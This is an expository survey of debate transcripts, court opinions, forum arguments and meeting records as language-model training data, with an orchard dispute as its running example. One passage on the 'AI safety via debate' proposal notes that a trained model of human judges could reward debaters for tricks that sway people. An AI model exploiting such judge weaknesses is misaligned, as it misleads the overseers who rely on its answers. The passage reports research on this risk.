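# Human deliberation as training data: debates, court opinions, peer review and meetings

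## What a record of deliberation contains and why models are trained on it

A deliberation record is a text in which two or more people give reasons to each other about a shared question, with the replies preserved. Debate transcripts, court hearings, peer reviews with replies from authors, and council minutes all fit this definition to some degree. Such records interest developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because these models acquire most of their abilities from text, and much of that text gives one person's finished opinion without the argument that led to it. Researchers gather the records into a corpus, a collection of texts prepared for study or for training a model. Corpora differ widely in what they contain.

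### One dispute and its six parts

Ruth, Imran and Tomasz look after a shared orchard, and three of its apple trees died over the winter. Ruth believes standing water killed the roots and wants to spend £900 on a drain. Imran suspects honey fungus, which spreads through the soil from dead stumps, and wants to dig the stumps out. Tomasz thinks the trees died of old age.

Imran shows a photograph of a white sheet of growth under the bark. Ruth answers that waterlogged roots rot too, and that one photograph isn't enough to tell one rot from another. She brings the rainfall log, which shows the wettest winter in eleven years. She also points out to Tomasz that trees of the same age at the top of the slope are healthy, and he changes his mind and agrees with her. They vote two to one for the drain, and Ruth writes in the minutes that all three dead trees stood in the wet row. In June, a laboratory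 finds honey fungus in a piece of root that Imran had posted to it.

A complete record of this would hold six things:

1. The opening view of each person, from before the others had any effect on it: water, fungus, age.
2. The replies, each with a link to the statement it answers. Ruth answers two people on two different points, and the order of speaking alone does not settle which remark was for whom.
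3. The evidence cited. This means the photograph and the rainfall log themselves, or a pointer to them, since a bare mention leaves nothing to check.
4. Changes of mind: Tomasz, after the remark about the healthy trees.
5. The resolution, which is the recorded outcome (a vote, verdict, score or decision), with the reasons for it. Here that is two to one for the drain, because of the wet row.
6. The ground truth, if it later became known. Ground truth is the correct answer, established independently of the people who argued about it, and in the orchard it is the laboratory's finding.

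These six parts make a checklist for describing any corpus. The orchard case has all six, which is rare, and its resolution (the vote) contradicts its ground truth (the laboratory result). A model trained on many cases to predict the vote learns what persuades people like Ruth and Tomasz, while one trained to predict the laboratory result may learn to give more weight to evidence like Imran's photograph. Both goals are reasonable, but a corpus that records resolutions without ground truth supports only the first.

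*A Data Blueprint for Adjudicating AI Debate*, a short paper from Brown University by Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, proposes a schema with three components. The debate dialogue is an ordered transcript that ties each paragraph to a speaker, a role and a stage of the debate, with notes on interruptions and laughter. Evidence grounding links every item of evidence to its source, its excerpt and its place in the argument. The adjudication trace pairs the decision with the justification given by the judge, the person or model that reads the debate and decides it. On the checklist above, the dialogue covers opening views and replies, evidence grounding covers part three, and the trace covers part five. Changes of mind mostly have to be inferred from the order of the turns or from shifts in an audience's vote. The schema has no separate component for ground truth, which fits the paper's goal of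 modeling how people decide, whether or not they decide correctly.

Liu and colleagues also report that existing debate datasets rarely include dialogue, evidence and adjudication together. They did not carry out a systematic survey, but their citations support the claim. Of the six datasets they sort under dialogue, evidence and outcomes, four appear under two headings and none under all three. This matters because someone who has the speeches and the verdict but not the evidence cannot tell whether the winner had better sources or better delivery.

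Even speaker labels carry information that is hard to recover once they are removed. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) hid the labels in transcripts of Intelligence Squared, a series of public debates, and had a language model assign each token to a speaker. (Tokens are the units of text a language model reads, each about three quarters of an English word.) The model assigned 82% of tokens correctly with two speakers and 69% with four.

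### What deliberation is not

A monologue that weighs both sides of a question can be excellent reasoning, but it lacks the part of deliberation that makes it useful, which is objections the speaker did not expect. If Imran had gone home and written an essay on the case for and against the drain, he would have chosen which objections to raise, and he would probably have chosen ones he could answer.

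A question and its answer are also not deliberation on their own. If Ruth asks a gardening website why her trees are dying and an expert replies "honey fungus", the exchange contains a claim and perhaps a reason, but no competing view. It becomes deliberation when a second expert disputes the answer and the first one responds.

Of the things related to deliberation, justification is the easiest to mistake for it, because it is full of reasons. Ruth's entry in the minutes is a justification: she wrote it after the vote to explain an outcome she already knew. Everything in it is true, but it leaves out Imran's photograph and the fact that Tomasz began with a different theory. Someone who read only the minutes would think the wet row had settled the matter from the start. Training a model on a thousand such entries would give it a thousand conclusions with supporting reasons, but hardly any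 reasons that were rejected. Court opinions are largely justification in this sense. On the checklist, justification belongs to part five and cannot replace parts one to four.

### How a model learns from text

In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token of a very large body of text. Given the words "all three dead trees stood in the wet", the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token that actually came next, "row", becomes slightly more probable. With enough text, the model learns grammar, facts and how people argue. Pretraining does not by itself teach the model to prefer good arguments, because it trains the model to predict Ruth's mistaken reply and Imran's correct suspicion in the same way.

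Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. It can still use next-token prediction, as in pretraining. *Point of Order* (2025) trains models to speak like particular participants in public meetings. A training example made from a meeting transcript contains a stretch of earlier speech with speaker labels, followed by the next utterance of the person the model has to imitate. Developers also train on preference pairs, which are two responses to the same input with one marked as better. This training pushes the model towards the response marked as better.

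In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, receives a score for each (the reward), and shifts towards outputs that score well, with no text to copy. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the method, explains that it is appealing because, for many tasks, nobody can easily demonstrate how to reach the right answer, but a program can check whether an answer is right. For example, it can check that software passes its tests or that a number matches the known result. The model then has to work out how to reach the answer by trial and error.

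The reward can also come from people. Usually they compare responses, and a second model learns to predict their preferences and assigns the scores. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review from a statistical perspective, compares this approach with rewards from a program that checks the answer. The program's reward is typically 0 or 1 with little noise, and the difficulty is finding a correct response among the many possible ones. With human feedback, the difficulty is that people disagree and are inconsistent. The review treats the two approaches as complementary and argues that human feedback is still necessary for tasks that are subjective or depend on context.

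### What the records could teach

The most obvious reason to train models on deliberation records is to teach them to argue and revise. Kim and colleagues have evidence that the conversational form helps. They fine-tuned some small models on reasoning written as a conversation and others on reasoning written as a monologue, then trained them by reinforcement learning on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The models fine-tuned on conversations improved faster, mainly early in training, in both model families tested. In a separate test, the researchers used a model derived from DeepSeek-R1, a system that writes out its reasoning before it answers. When they amplified an internal feature that responds to exclamations of surprise in conversation, such as "Oh!", accuracy on 1,024 Countdown puzzles rose from 27.1% to 54.8%.

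This experiment only partly supports training on human records, because the conversations used for fine-tuning were simulated. It suggests that the form of dialogue helps, but it doesn't test whether people have to supply the dialogue. Kim and colleagues also found that a model given no conversational examples, and rewarded only for accuracy and correct formatting, began to question itself and switch perspectives on its own. Records may therefore only speed up the development of habits that reinforcement learning would produce anyway, at least on puzzles with a checkable answer.

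Several machine-learning conferences publish their reviews, authors' replies and decisions on the website OpenReview. In *OpenReview Should be Protected and Leveraged as a Community Asset for Research*, Sun, Shen and van der Schaar (2025) argue for using these threads as data because they contain experts responding to disagreement, clarifying claims and reaching consensus about real work, whereas many current datasets are synthetic or come from crowd workers. Theirs is a position paper and does not measure the benefit of using the data.

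Another reason concerns judges, and it goes back to a proposal for training AI systems on questions too hard for a human supervisor to assess unaided. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a zero-sum game in which two agents answer a question and then take turns making short statements, after which a human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. Readers often take debate for a way of getting better answers out of a finished model, but it was proposed as a training method, and a trained model can state its answer without a debate. The model learns through self-play, a form of reinforcement learning in which copies of a model compete and the result supplies the reward, as in the programs that mastered Go. The method depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, and the paper treats whether this holds in a given setting as an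 empirical question. Its experiment used no language. Two programs revealed pixels of a handwritten digit to a third, which had to name the digit. With six pixels, the third program's accuracy was 59.4% when the pixels were chosen at random and 88.9% when the two programs debated. The game also differs from the orchard example, where Tomasz's change of mind is among the most instructive moments in the record. A debater who abandons one answer for a better one has conceded and loses. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that this is unnatural in human discussion, where both sides learn.

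Human judges cannot sit through every game of a training run, so Irving and colleagues suggested training a model to predict their verdicts and letting it decide most debates. Such a model needs examples of people judging, and Liu and colleagues add that these should be realistic. Human judges, even court judges with long training, vary a good deal in their verdicts and rely on mental shortcuts, and the reward signal will have the same faults if their verdicts are treated as the truth. Liu and colleagues therefore want each verdict stored with the judge's reasons and a note of the judge's expertise. A follow-up project, *Models of Humans for Adjudicating AI Debate*, tests whether moving an advantage, such as a particular type of argument, from one side of a debate to the other changes the winner. Its web page gave September 2026 as the target for a first version with a full dataset. A developer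 needs a faithful model of human judging to find out which tricks work on people, but it seems hard to avoid rewarding debaters for those tricks when the same model supplies the reward in training.

The remaining reason seems hard to separate from the limits of automatic checking, because on many questions no program can determine who was right.

 

Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, call a question conceptual when nobody has realistic access to the true answer or an accepted method for finding it, but people can still make progress by debating arguments. Most of philosophy is like this. Because conclusions can't be checked against a known answer, they rate arguments instead. The dataset holds 951 critiques of 442 short positions, with scores from 0 to 1 for qualities such as how central the attacked point is and how successfully the critique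 attacks it.

One of the positions is an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline; all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true; therefore Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three raters gave this critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, presumably because the premise only reports what somebody believes. Claude Opus 4, a model from 2025, gave it 0.9. Another critique is that the second premise hides the moral claim, and the same raters gave it 0.95, 1 and 1. The raters agreed on which objection works, even though whether facts can ever yield an "ought" is still an open question.

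Cooper and colleagues then tested whether models rank critiques better when they reason at length before scoring. Random guessing gives an error of 0.173 on their measure. With extended reasoning, Claude Opus 4.1's error fell from 0.090 to 0.086, while Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 0.098 to 0.112. The researchers' best guess is that developers train this kind of reasoning mainly on mathematics and code, where programs can check the answers, and that the skill does not carry over to ranking critiques. The models tested are now more than a year old. The ratings are also limited because one person, Emery Cooper, supplied 946 of the 1,458. In addition, the long critiques that the team wrote itself are almost always strong, so a model could score well by recognising their style.

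### Counting disputes as well as tokens

Developers usually state the size of a corpus in tokens. This is roughly the right measure for pretraining, where the model learns to predict every token, but it is misleading for any use that depends on how disputes end. If the three orchard keepers had argued for six hours, the transcript would have had about 70,000 tokens but still only one vote and one laboratory result.

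*Point of Order* uses three datasets: 10 transcripts of DC Court of Appeals hearings (193,712 words), 32 of Albemarle County School Board meetings (594,253 words) and 80 of Waipā District Council sessions (933,272 words). Together they contain about 2.3 million tokens. The number of disputes can differ from the number of transcripts, because public meetings mix policy debate with staff reports and procedural motions, and one evening may contain five disputes or none. Each training example includes at most 1,024 tokens of earlier speech, or about 770 words, while the average transcript runs to between 11,700 and 19,400 words depending on the dataset. When a speaker answers a point made an hour earlier, the example therefore doesn't include that point.

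Other units can be as misleading as tokens. Sun and colleagues compare fifteen datasets in a table whose sizes include 170,000 comparisons, 506 threads and 41 dialogues, which can't be converted into a common unit. *SAD* (2026), a dataset of argumentative dialogues, contains 392,822 dialogues averaging about 610 tokens, but only 20,619 distinct topics, or about 19 dialogues per topic. The dialogues also seem to overlap, because at an average of 3.69 turns they should total about 1.45 million turns, yet the dataset has only 722,812 utterances, about half that number. Many dialogues are probably branches of the same discussion and share its opening. If so, the number of separate disputes is somewhere between the number of topics and the number of dialogues. If researchers split such a corpus randomly into training and test sets, branches of the same argument will end up in both, inflating the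 test scores.

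## Competitive, broadcast and online debates

In debate competitions, two sides answer each other on a fixed question and a judge picks a winner. But the largest debate datasets consist almost entirely of material that debaters prepared beforehand, and transcripts of what they then said to each other are much scarcer. Online forums preserve some parts of an argument better than either the prepared material or the transcripts.

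### A round from motion to decision

In American policy debate, two teams of two students argue over a broad motion that stays the same for the whole school year. *DebateSum* (Roush and Balaji, 2020) lists the motions for seven years. In 2019–2020, for example, students debated whether the federal government should substantially reduce arms sales from the United States.

Suppose the affirmative team, which has to defend this motion, proposes to end sales to one country. The negative team may argue that the plan would do harm, or offer a better plan of its own. *OpenDebateEvidence* (Roush, Shabazz and colleagues, 2024) describes a round of about 90 minutes with eight speeches, two by each debater. Debaters may introduce new arguments only in the constructive speeches, which come first. The later speeches are for refutation, and debaters also question each other in periods of cross-examination.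 Most serious competitors speak extremely fast, because technical details of the evidence usually decide a round and each team wants to present as much evidence as it can. The judge can reread that evidence before choosing a winner.

Very little of a competitive debate reaches a dataset. The evidence does, because teams upload their files to OpenCaseList, a public wiki where opponents can study them in advance. The National Speech and Debate Association also publishes pairings and results on a website called Tabroom. Neither site has the speeches or the cross-examination, so the record lacks the moments when a debater had to answer a question the other side chose. It also lacks most of the debaters' expertise. Experienced debaters constantly assess whether a passage supports the claim attached to it and how well it will survive predictable replies, but Roush and colleagues report that debaters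 almost never write those judgments down.

### Evidence cards

Debaters call a piece of evidence a card, because they once cut passages out of magazines and glued them to physical cards. A modern card is a section of a Word document. It has a tag, which is a short claim in the debater's own words, followed by a citation and a long passage copied from the source. The debater underlines the parts that matter and highlights the words to read aloud. Each card also has a "pocket" label for the speech it belongs in and a "hat" label for the broader argument it supports, such as an "Oil Disadvantage".

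Debaters often write the tag first and then look for a passage that fits it, and their underlining can skip every qualification the author made. A card is therefore a poor guide to what its source supports overall. The card does keep the surrounding passage, so a careful reader can catch some of these omissions.

DebateSum is a collection of cards that students and coaches produced, mostly at summer camps, over seven years. It has 187,386 documents and 101 million words. The average document is 520 words long, while the claim that a debater attached to it is 14 words long. So debaters wrote less than 3% of the text, and the rest comes from journalists, academics and officials who were not replying to anybody in the debate. (The paper on OpenDebateEvidence gives DebateSum's size as 240,566 examples. The lower figure covers only unique documents of more than 100 words, which may explain the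 difference.)

OpenDebateEvidence has the same kind of content on a larger scale. It draws on OpenCaseList, covers the seasons from 2014 to 2022 and includes 3.5 million documents with full text. The documents average 5,270 characters, which makes roughly 4.6 billion tokens at about four characters per token. But teams across the country read the same successful cards, so many of the documents are near-duplicates. The version without them has 756,178 rows, or about one billion tokens if the average length stays the same.

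Until recently, each row also gave the tournament, round, opponent and judge. Combining these with the results on Tabroom could have shown whether the team that carried a card had won. In late May 2026 the model and dataset hosting site Hugging Face delisted the corpus because its metadata identified the debaters, including people who had competed as high school students. The original release had shortened their names, but another column kept file names that contained their full surnames. Roush and colleagues republished the corpus at the end of July without 26 of its columns, including those for tournament, round, opponent and judge. The text of the cards is unchanged, and matching it against the wiki could still link some cards to results, but that would also identify the students again.

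The same release includes 85,600 cards that a language model has rated on 25 fields, such as the credibility of the author and the strength of the link between evidence and claim. The ratings are meant to supply the expert judgments that debaters don't write down. Roush and colleagues suggest using them to study whether a model's view of an argument's strength agrees with competitive outcomes, but that would require a link to results, which the release no longer provides. A model trained on the ratings would learn another model's opinion of the evidence, and Roush and colleagues warn that nobody has checked the ratings against human experts at scale.

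### Corpora that keep the speeches

The public debate series Intelligence Squared comes closer to a full record than the card collections do. *Conversational Flow in Oxford-style Debates* (Zhang, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) collects 108 of its American debates from September 2006 to September 2015. Two or three experts argue on each side. Each gives a seven-minute opening statement, then the two sides question each other and take questions from the moderator and audience for about half an hour, and each speaker has two minutes to conclude. The average debate has 12,801 words in 117 turns, so the corpus has about 1.4 million words, or a little under two million tokens. The cards of OpenDebateEvidence contain roughly 500 times as much text, even without duplicates.

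*Winning on the Merits* (2017), a separate study, used 118 debates from the series, and the side in favour of the motion won 60 of them. It cautions that its findings may not carry over to other debates, because the speakers and audience are more educated than in most public debates and the format is more structured. The same caution applies to any model trained on this material.

Debating competitions can supply the verdicts of trained judges, which a television audience can't. *Debatebench* (2025) has 256 speeches from 32 British Parliamentary debates, with official speech scores and team rankings. The scores don't show which arguments earned them. *This House Debates AI*, by Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, has more detailed verdicts. The researchers staged 100 six-turn debates, each between a language model and one of 20 experienced human debaters. Five raters judged each debate,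 and every rater named a winner and gave scores on 11 dimensions, so a reader can at least see where the raters disagreed. But one speaker in each debate was a model, so the corpus is only partly a record of human argument.

Two other collections of spoken debate come from IBM and from university tournaments. IBM, which built the debating system Project Debater, released a set of 60 recorded speeches. These are useful for studying how people present a case aloud, but less useful for studying deliberation, which requires people to answer each other. VivesDebate, which Roush and colleagues describe as a multilingual audio dataset of debate tournaments, is one of the few debate corpora that go beyond English.

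QT30 comes from *Question Time*, a BBC programme in which politicians and other guests answer questions from an audience. Annotators marked which statements support or attack which others, making the replies unusually easy to trace. *Argument Structure Prediction in Online Conversations* (Bhargava, Tonelli and colleagues, 2026) uses the 837 of its 1,478 excerpts that were short enough and contained enough argument for the experiments. These excerpts contain 4,451 support relations and 706 attack relations, so about 14% are attacks. The panellists seem to put much more effort into supporting claims than contesting them. In a similar corpus of Reddit comments about the 2016 American presidential debates, 29% of the relations are attacks. *Question Time* ends without a vote or a decision, so QT30 has no resolution to learn from.

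In *DEBISS*, de Souza, Pereira and colleagues (2026) recorded 67 first-year computer science students in Brazil, in 16 groups of three to five. All the groups discussed the effects of generative AI on society, producing a little over nine and a half hours of recordings and 130,697 tokens. Students defended their own views, with no teams or assigned positions. At the end of the session, they all had to say whether their opinion had changed. They then filled in a form that asked who had been the best debater and why. The form therefore records participants' reasons for judging one another's performance, but no verdict on the question they discussed.

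The largest collection of recordings is LAION-Debate, which LAION (2024), a nonprofit that publishes open datasets for machine learning, released in June 2024. It is a list of links to 2,700 hours of YouTube recordings from the Oxford and Cambridge Unions, without transcripts. If transcribed, the recordings would make about 37 million tokens at the Brazilian students' speaking rate, though some of that would be interviews with prominent guests. A copy of the project's file list from August 2025 still included no transcripts. LAION had added only two archives with "comment" in their names, which probably contain viewers' comments. LAION gives the licence as Apache 2.0 in its announcement but as MIT on its Hugging Face page. Both are permissive, but neither is likely to cover the recordings, which belong to other people.

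| Corpus | Size | Language | Licence or access | Recorded outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenDebateEvidence | 3.5 million cards, 756,178 without near-duplicates | English | Public; the paper relies on fair use | None since July 2026 |
| Intelligence Squared | 108 debates, about 1.4 million words | English | Public download; no licence in the paper | Audience votes before and after |
| QT30 | 1,478 excerpts | English | Public repository of argument corpora | None |
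| DEBISS | 16 debates, 130,697 tokens | Brazilian Portuguese | Public, for research | Stated changes of opinion; choice of best debater |
| LAION-Debate | Links to 2,700 hours | Mainly English | Apache 2.0 or MIT; access on request | None |
| SAD | 392,822 dialogues | English | Academic, non-commercial | User votes on comments |

### Scoring a debate and a card

One Intelligence Squared debate was on the motion "Millennials don't stand a chance". The audience voted before and after, and the For side won by gaining 20 percentage points while the Against side gained 5. Roush and colleagues print a card tagged with the claim that capitalist accumulation is unsustainable and causes extinction. The card's source is a 2023 article by the sociologist William Robinson. The two records have nearly opposite scores on the six-part checklist.

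| Part | "Millennials" debate | Capitalism card |
|---|---|---|
| Opening views | Yes: speakers' opening statements and the audience's first vote | One side's claim only |
| Replies | Yes, in order and with speakers, but without links to the statements they answer | None |
| Evidence | Mentioned aloud, seldom traceable | Yes: citation and full passage |
| Changes of mind | Only as audience totals | None |
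| Resolution | Yes, but without reasons | None |
| Ground truth | None | None |

The treatment of evidence differs most. An Against speaker in the debate told the audience that 73% of millennials had volunteered for a nonprofit in 2012. A For speaker reinterpreted the figure, replying that young people volunteer to improve their college applications or because their high school requires it. But the transcript doesn't link to a survey, so it gives a model trained on it no way to check the number or the rebuttal. The card has a source that anyone can look up, but no reply.

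The published audience votes can't show whether anyone switched sides. Intelligence Squared decides the winner by vote shift, which is the percentage of the audience that supports a side after the debate minus the percentage that supported it before. In the "Millennials" debate, For gained 20 points and Against gained 5, so the undecided share must have fallen by 25 points. All of these gains could have come from undecided voters, with nobody switching sides. Or 10 points could have moved from Against to For, while 10 points of the undecided joined For and 15 joined Against. Both give the same published result, but in the second case a tenth of the audience reversed its opinion, and a developer who wants to teach a model what changes minds would want to know which arguments persuaded them.

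If the side with more votes at the end won, popular positions would usually win regardless of what anyone said on stage. Vote shift corrects for this, but it overcorrects when opinion is already lopsided. A side that starts with 90% of the audience can gain at most 10 points. A side that goes from 20% to 35% beats one that goes from 60% to 65%, even though 65% of the audience still favors the losing side. When the popular position is correct, its defenders are therefore at a disadvantage.

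Audiences seem to favour speakers who engage with the other side. Zhang and colleagues looked for words that one side introduced during the discussion and the other side then took up. Winning teams took up more of their opponents' words than losing teams did. Annotators read 50 such cases and found that the team taking up the words was challenging its opponents' point in 26 and supporting it in 7. Most of the remaining cases were not genuine shared points.

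The effect is modest, however. A model that used these patterns predicted the winner 65% of the time, against 50% for guessing, while a model that counted only laughter and applause was right 60% of the time. Over 105 debates (the researchers left out three ties), that is a difference of about five debates. In 30% of debates, the two sides' shifts differed by fewer than 10 points, so a small difference can decide which side is labelled the winner. These results measure persuasion. Researchers can measure whether an audience moved towards the truth only where the question has a known answer, as in some experiments with groups.

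### Arguments on online forums

ChangeMyView is a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. On the checklist, it has some advantages over a formal debate. The opening post gives reasons for a view that its author presumably holds. Reddit stores each reply under the comment it answers, so readers don't have to infer who was responding to whom. The forum's rules also ask authors to mark any reply that changes their mind with a "delta". A corpus that preserves these marks records changes of mind that even Intelligence Squared lacks.

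*SAD* takes its dialogues from discussions on this forum between March 2016 and September 2020. A Reddit discussion branches like a tree, and SAD treats each path through the tree as a separate dialogue, so the dialogues overlap and the corpus has fewer distinct utterances than turns. For example, if someone posts an opinion, one person replies, and three others answer that reply, SAD would count these five utterances as three dialogues of three turns each, or nine turns in total. The opening post and the first reply would each appear three times. Across the whole corpus, the average utterance appears in two dialogues.

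The lengths also fit this explanation. The average utterance in SAD has 120 tokens, but the average dialogue length divided by the average number of turns is 165 tokens. One would expect this gap if the opening posts, which the dialogues share most often, are longer than the replies. The repetition also affects size comparisons with other corpora, because the dialogues total about 240 million tokens but the distinct utterances total only about 87 million.

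Data cleaning may have removed some of SAD's most instructive moments. Because short comments were considered uninformative, SAD deletes any comment with fewer than ten words and everything after it on that path. Concessions are often that brief ("Fair point, I hadn't thought of that" has seven words), so this rule would remove them along with whatever the speakers said next. SAD measures outcomes by the number of votes each comment received. Votes reflect how much readers liked a comment, and probably also how early it appeared and how many people saw it, whereas a delta comes from the person whose view was being challenged.

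Online exchanges are also short. SAD's dialogues average fewer than four turns and never exceed 11, so a typical one has a claim, an objection, an answer and perhaps one more reply. A model can learn from these how to rebut a point, but they are too short to show two people discovering, after an hour, that they meant different things by the same word. An Intelligence Squared debate, with 117 turns, is long enough for this to happen.

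Kialo, a website for structured argument, keeps discussions from wandering by having users place short claims for and against a thesis in a tree, where each claim supports or attacks the one above it. SAD's survey of earlier corpora lists a Kialo dataset with 82,728 examples. The links between claims are clearer than in any transcript, but the tree is less like a record of people arguing, and it is hard to tell from it who gave way to whom. The Internet Argument Corpus is closer to ordinary talk. De Souza and colleagues describe it as a collection of forum discussions annotated for stance, quality and relevance. They also point out that online corpora in general contain noise, informal language and varying structure, which make consistent annotation difficult.

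### What assigned sides do to the argument

In policy debate, students prepare both sides of the motion and argue each equally often over a tournament, so an opening speech isn't evidence of what the speaker believes. As in the debate game that Irving and colleagues proposed, a concession loses the round, so debaters have no reason to change their minds aloud as Tomasz did. More data would not fix either problem. A model trained on enough of this text might become good at defending any position and have few examples of anyone giving one up. The speakers at Intelligence Squared are experts who probably believe most of what they argue, but they too are there to win over the audience.

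Defenders of the format can argue, with some justification, that assigned sides yield the strongest case for both positions. When people choose their own side, how well a position is defended depends on who turns up. In the orchard, only Imran suspected honey fungus. If he had missed the meeting, nobody would have shown the photograph, and the record would not have mentioned fungus. If the keepers had assigned someone to argue for fungus, that person would have had to look under the bark. Assigning sides also separates the quality of a position from the skill of the people who hold it. If the same students argue both sides equally often and one side still wins most rounds, the arguments, the rules or the judges' leanings are more likely to be the reason than the debaters. This analysis needs the results of individual rounds, which OpenDebateEvidence can no longer supply.

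The weak point of the reply is the word "strongest", because competitors look for the case that is hardest to beat in 90 minutes before a particular judge. Roush and Balaji describe a stock of popular arguments that teams can use on any topic and for either side, many of them philosophical critiques of the plan or of the state itself. The capitalism card appears to be one of these. It could answer a plan about arms sales, schools or ocean exploration, which makes it useful to a busy team, but someone who wanted to know whether to reduce arms sales would learn little from it. Teams must also present a full case for each side even when one side has almost no good arguments, and a reader who sees two well-documented cases of equal length may conclude that the evidence is balanced.

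Debates with assigned sides seem well suited to teaching a model to find arguments for a position it might otherwise dismiss, but teaching it when to abandon a position requires speakers who hold real views and are free to change them. DEBISS has such speakers, and each was asked directly whether their opinion had changed, but it has only 16 debates, all on the same theme. ChangeMyView has many more people who are willing to admit in public that they were wrong, but the training data will show this only if whoever prepares it keeps the short comments in which they do so.

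## Court opinions, dissents and oral argument

Court judges, unlike competitive debaters, hear both sides before choosing one, and they can change their minds until they publish a decision. They also explain their decisions at length, and in the United States anyone may copy what they write. The resulting collections of opinions are larger than any collection of debates. But judges argue with each other in private, and they publish mostly the outcome and the reasons for it.

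### An appeal from briefs to opinion

Suppose the orchard keepers' new drain floods a neighbour's garden. She sues, a jury awards her damages, and the keepers appeal because they think the judge explained the law incorrectly to the jury.

In a US federal appeals court, the lawyers for each side first file briefs, which are written arguments that cite statutes and earlier cases. A panel of three judges reads the briefs and may question the lawyers at oral argument, although panels decide many appeals without it. The panel then meets in private to discuss the case and take a provisional vote. A member of the majority drafts an opinion and sends it to the other two judges, who may ask for changes before joining it. A judge who accepts the result for different reasons can write a concurrence, and one who rejects the result can write a dissent. These drafts also circulate, and occasionally one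 persuades another judge to switch sides.

| Stage | Who gives reasons to whom | Public in the United States? |
|---|---|---|
| Jury deliberation at the trial | Jurors to each other | No, only the verdict |
| Briefs | Lawyers to the court | Usually |
| Oral argument | Lawyers and court judges to each other | Usually, as a recording or transcript |
| Conference | Court judges to each other | No |
| Drafts | Court judges to each other | No |
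| Opinion of the court | The majority to its readers | Yes |
| Concurrence or dissent | Individual court judges to the same readers | Yes, if anyone writes one |

Judges answer each other in conference and in the drafts they exchange. Without these, the record lacks two of the six items on the checklist, the judges' opening views and their changes of mind. If one judge on the panel had sided with the neighbour until a colleague's draft persuaded her otherwise, readers would see only a unanimous decision for the keepers. Some Supreme Court justices left conference notes and drafts among their private papers, which libraries opened years later, but these cover a small share of cases. The published opinion is a justification, like Ruth's entry in the minutes, and judges write it for the parties, lower courts and the public.

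Juries leave even less of a record, because they usually return a verdict without reasons. US courts refuse most testimony from jurors about what they said to each other, and in England and Wales a juror who reveals it normally commits a crime. Nobody keeps a transcript of jury deliberations, although they contain much of what a deliberation corpus should record, including people who start out disagreeing and have to reach a decision together.

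Outsiders cannot easily measure how much disagreement this secrecy hides, because they cannot compare a court's conference with its opinion. They can make a similar comparison for the US Federal Reserve, whose interest-rate committee publishes a short statement after each meeting and the full transcript about five years later. *GPT Deciphering Fedspeak* (2024) used GPT-4 to score both for whether they leaned towards tighter or looser policy, and counted a document as containing dissent if at least one score leaned each way. By this measure, 47% of statements and 82% of transcripts contained dissent. More than 69% of the meetings whose statement showed no dissent had a transcript that did.

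The measure probably exaggerates the gap. It scores statements by sentence and transcripts by speaker, and a long discussion among many speakers has more chances to produce one score of each kind. People can also hold different views without casting a dissenting vote, and setting interest rates is different from deciding legal cases. Even so, the result is a reason to doubt that the judges all agreed when a court's opinion shows no disagreement.

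### Why most opinions have one voice

An opinion has one author, or several who have agreed on the text, and everyone else appears in it only as its authors describe them. The keepers' lawyer might spend forty pages arguing that the drain follows the natural slope of the land, and the judge might summarise the argument in one sentence of the opinion and reject it in the next.

*LAMUS* (Wang, Pobbathi and Chen, 2026) divides opinions of the US Supreme Court and Texas criminal appeals from 1921 to 2025 into about 2.9 million sentences. A language model labelled each sentence as fact, issue, rule, analysis, conclusion or other, and people checked some of the labels. The labels describe the steps of one person's argument, so there is no label for the speaker or the side.

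For *HKJudge* (Xuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), ten graduate students of legal linguistics labeled 4,000 Hong Kong criminal judgments sentence by sentence. About 60% of the labels mark facts, 28% mark the court's own reasoning and under 4% mark the result. The "facts" include the parties' arguments, admissions and objections, because the court reports these without evaluating them. *HKJudge* notes that a party's argument and a court's reasoning can look much alike on the page, so the annotators had to work out whose view each sentence expressed. A model trained on unlabeled opinions has to do the same, with the losing argument given mainly in the words of the judge who rejected it.

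### The large collections

The Caselaw Access Project consists of nearly 40 million pages of US federal and state decisions. CourtListener, a free online archive, adds over 900,000 cases from 479 courts. In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) combined the two for a collection of public-domain and openly licensed text. Filtering reduced the combined set from 6.9 million documents to 6.7 million. The remaining cases contain 19.4 billion tokens, or about 2,900 per case, and made up 1.9% of the text on which they trained a model.

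*Pile of Law* (Henderson, Krass and colleagues, 2022), the older of the two large collections, lists 7.65 billion words of CourtListener opinions in 3.39 million documents and another 2.55 billion words in 1.12 million documents. These appear to be separate parts of the collection, since the sizes of all its sources add up to the stated 256 gigabytes only if both parts are counted. Together they contain 10.2 billion words, or about 13.6 billion tokens. The average document has about 2,260 words, close to the average in the Common Pile. Both collections draw on CourtListener and must share many documents, so adding their totals would count those documents twice.

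Henderson and colleagues describe opinions as more authoritative and less argumentative in style, and they added court filings to make up for this. The filings total 7.15 billion words in about two million documents. They go back only to 2018 because of limits on how fast the team could download them. They include the briefs, in which each side argues against the other, but also exhibits, interim opinions and miscellaneous case records, so only part of the total is argument. A developer who wanted both sides of a dispute would have to pick out the briefs and match each one to the opposing brief and the final opinion.

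### From all cases to opposed opinions

When a judge dissents, the record has two expert texts that reach opposite answers from the same facts and law. The judges often respond to each other's arguments, because they see one another's drafts before publication. This makes a published dissent the closest thing to an exchange between the judges who decided the case.

The Supreme Court produces many such pairs for its size. *CuRIAM* (2023), a corpus about how justices interpret legal language, contains 32 opinions from 18 cases in the Court's 2019 term. If each case had one majority opinion, the other 14 were concurrences or dissents.

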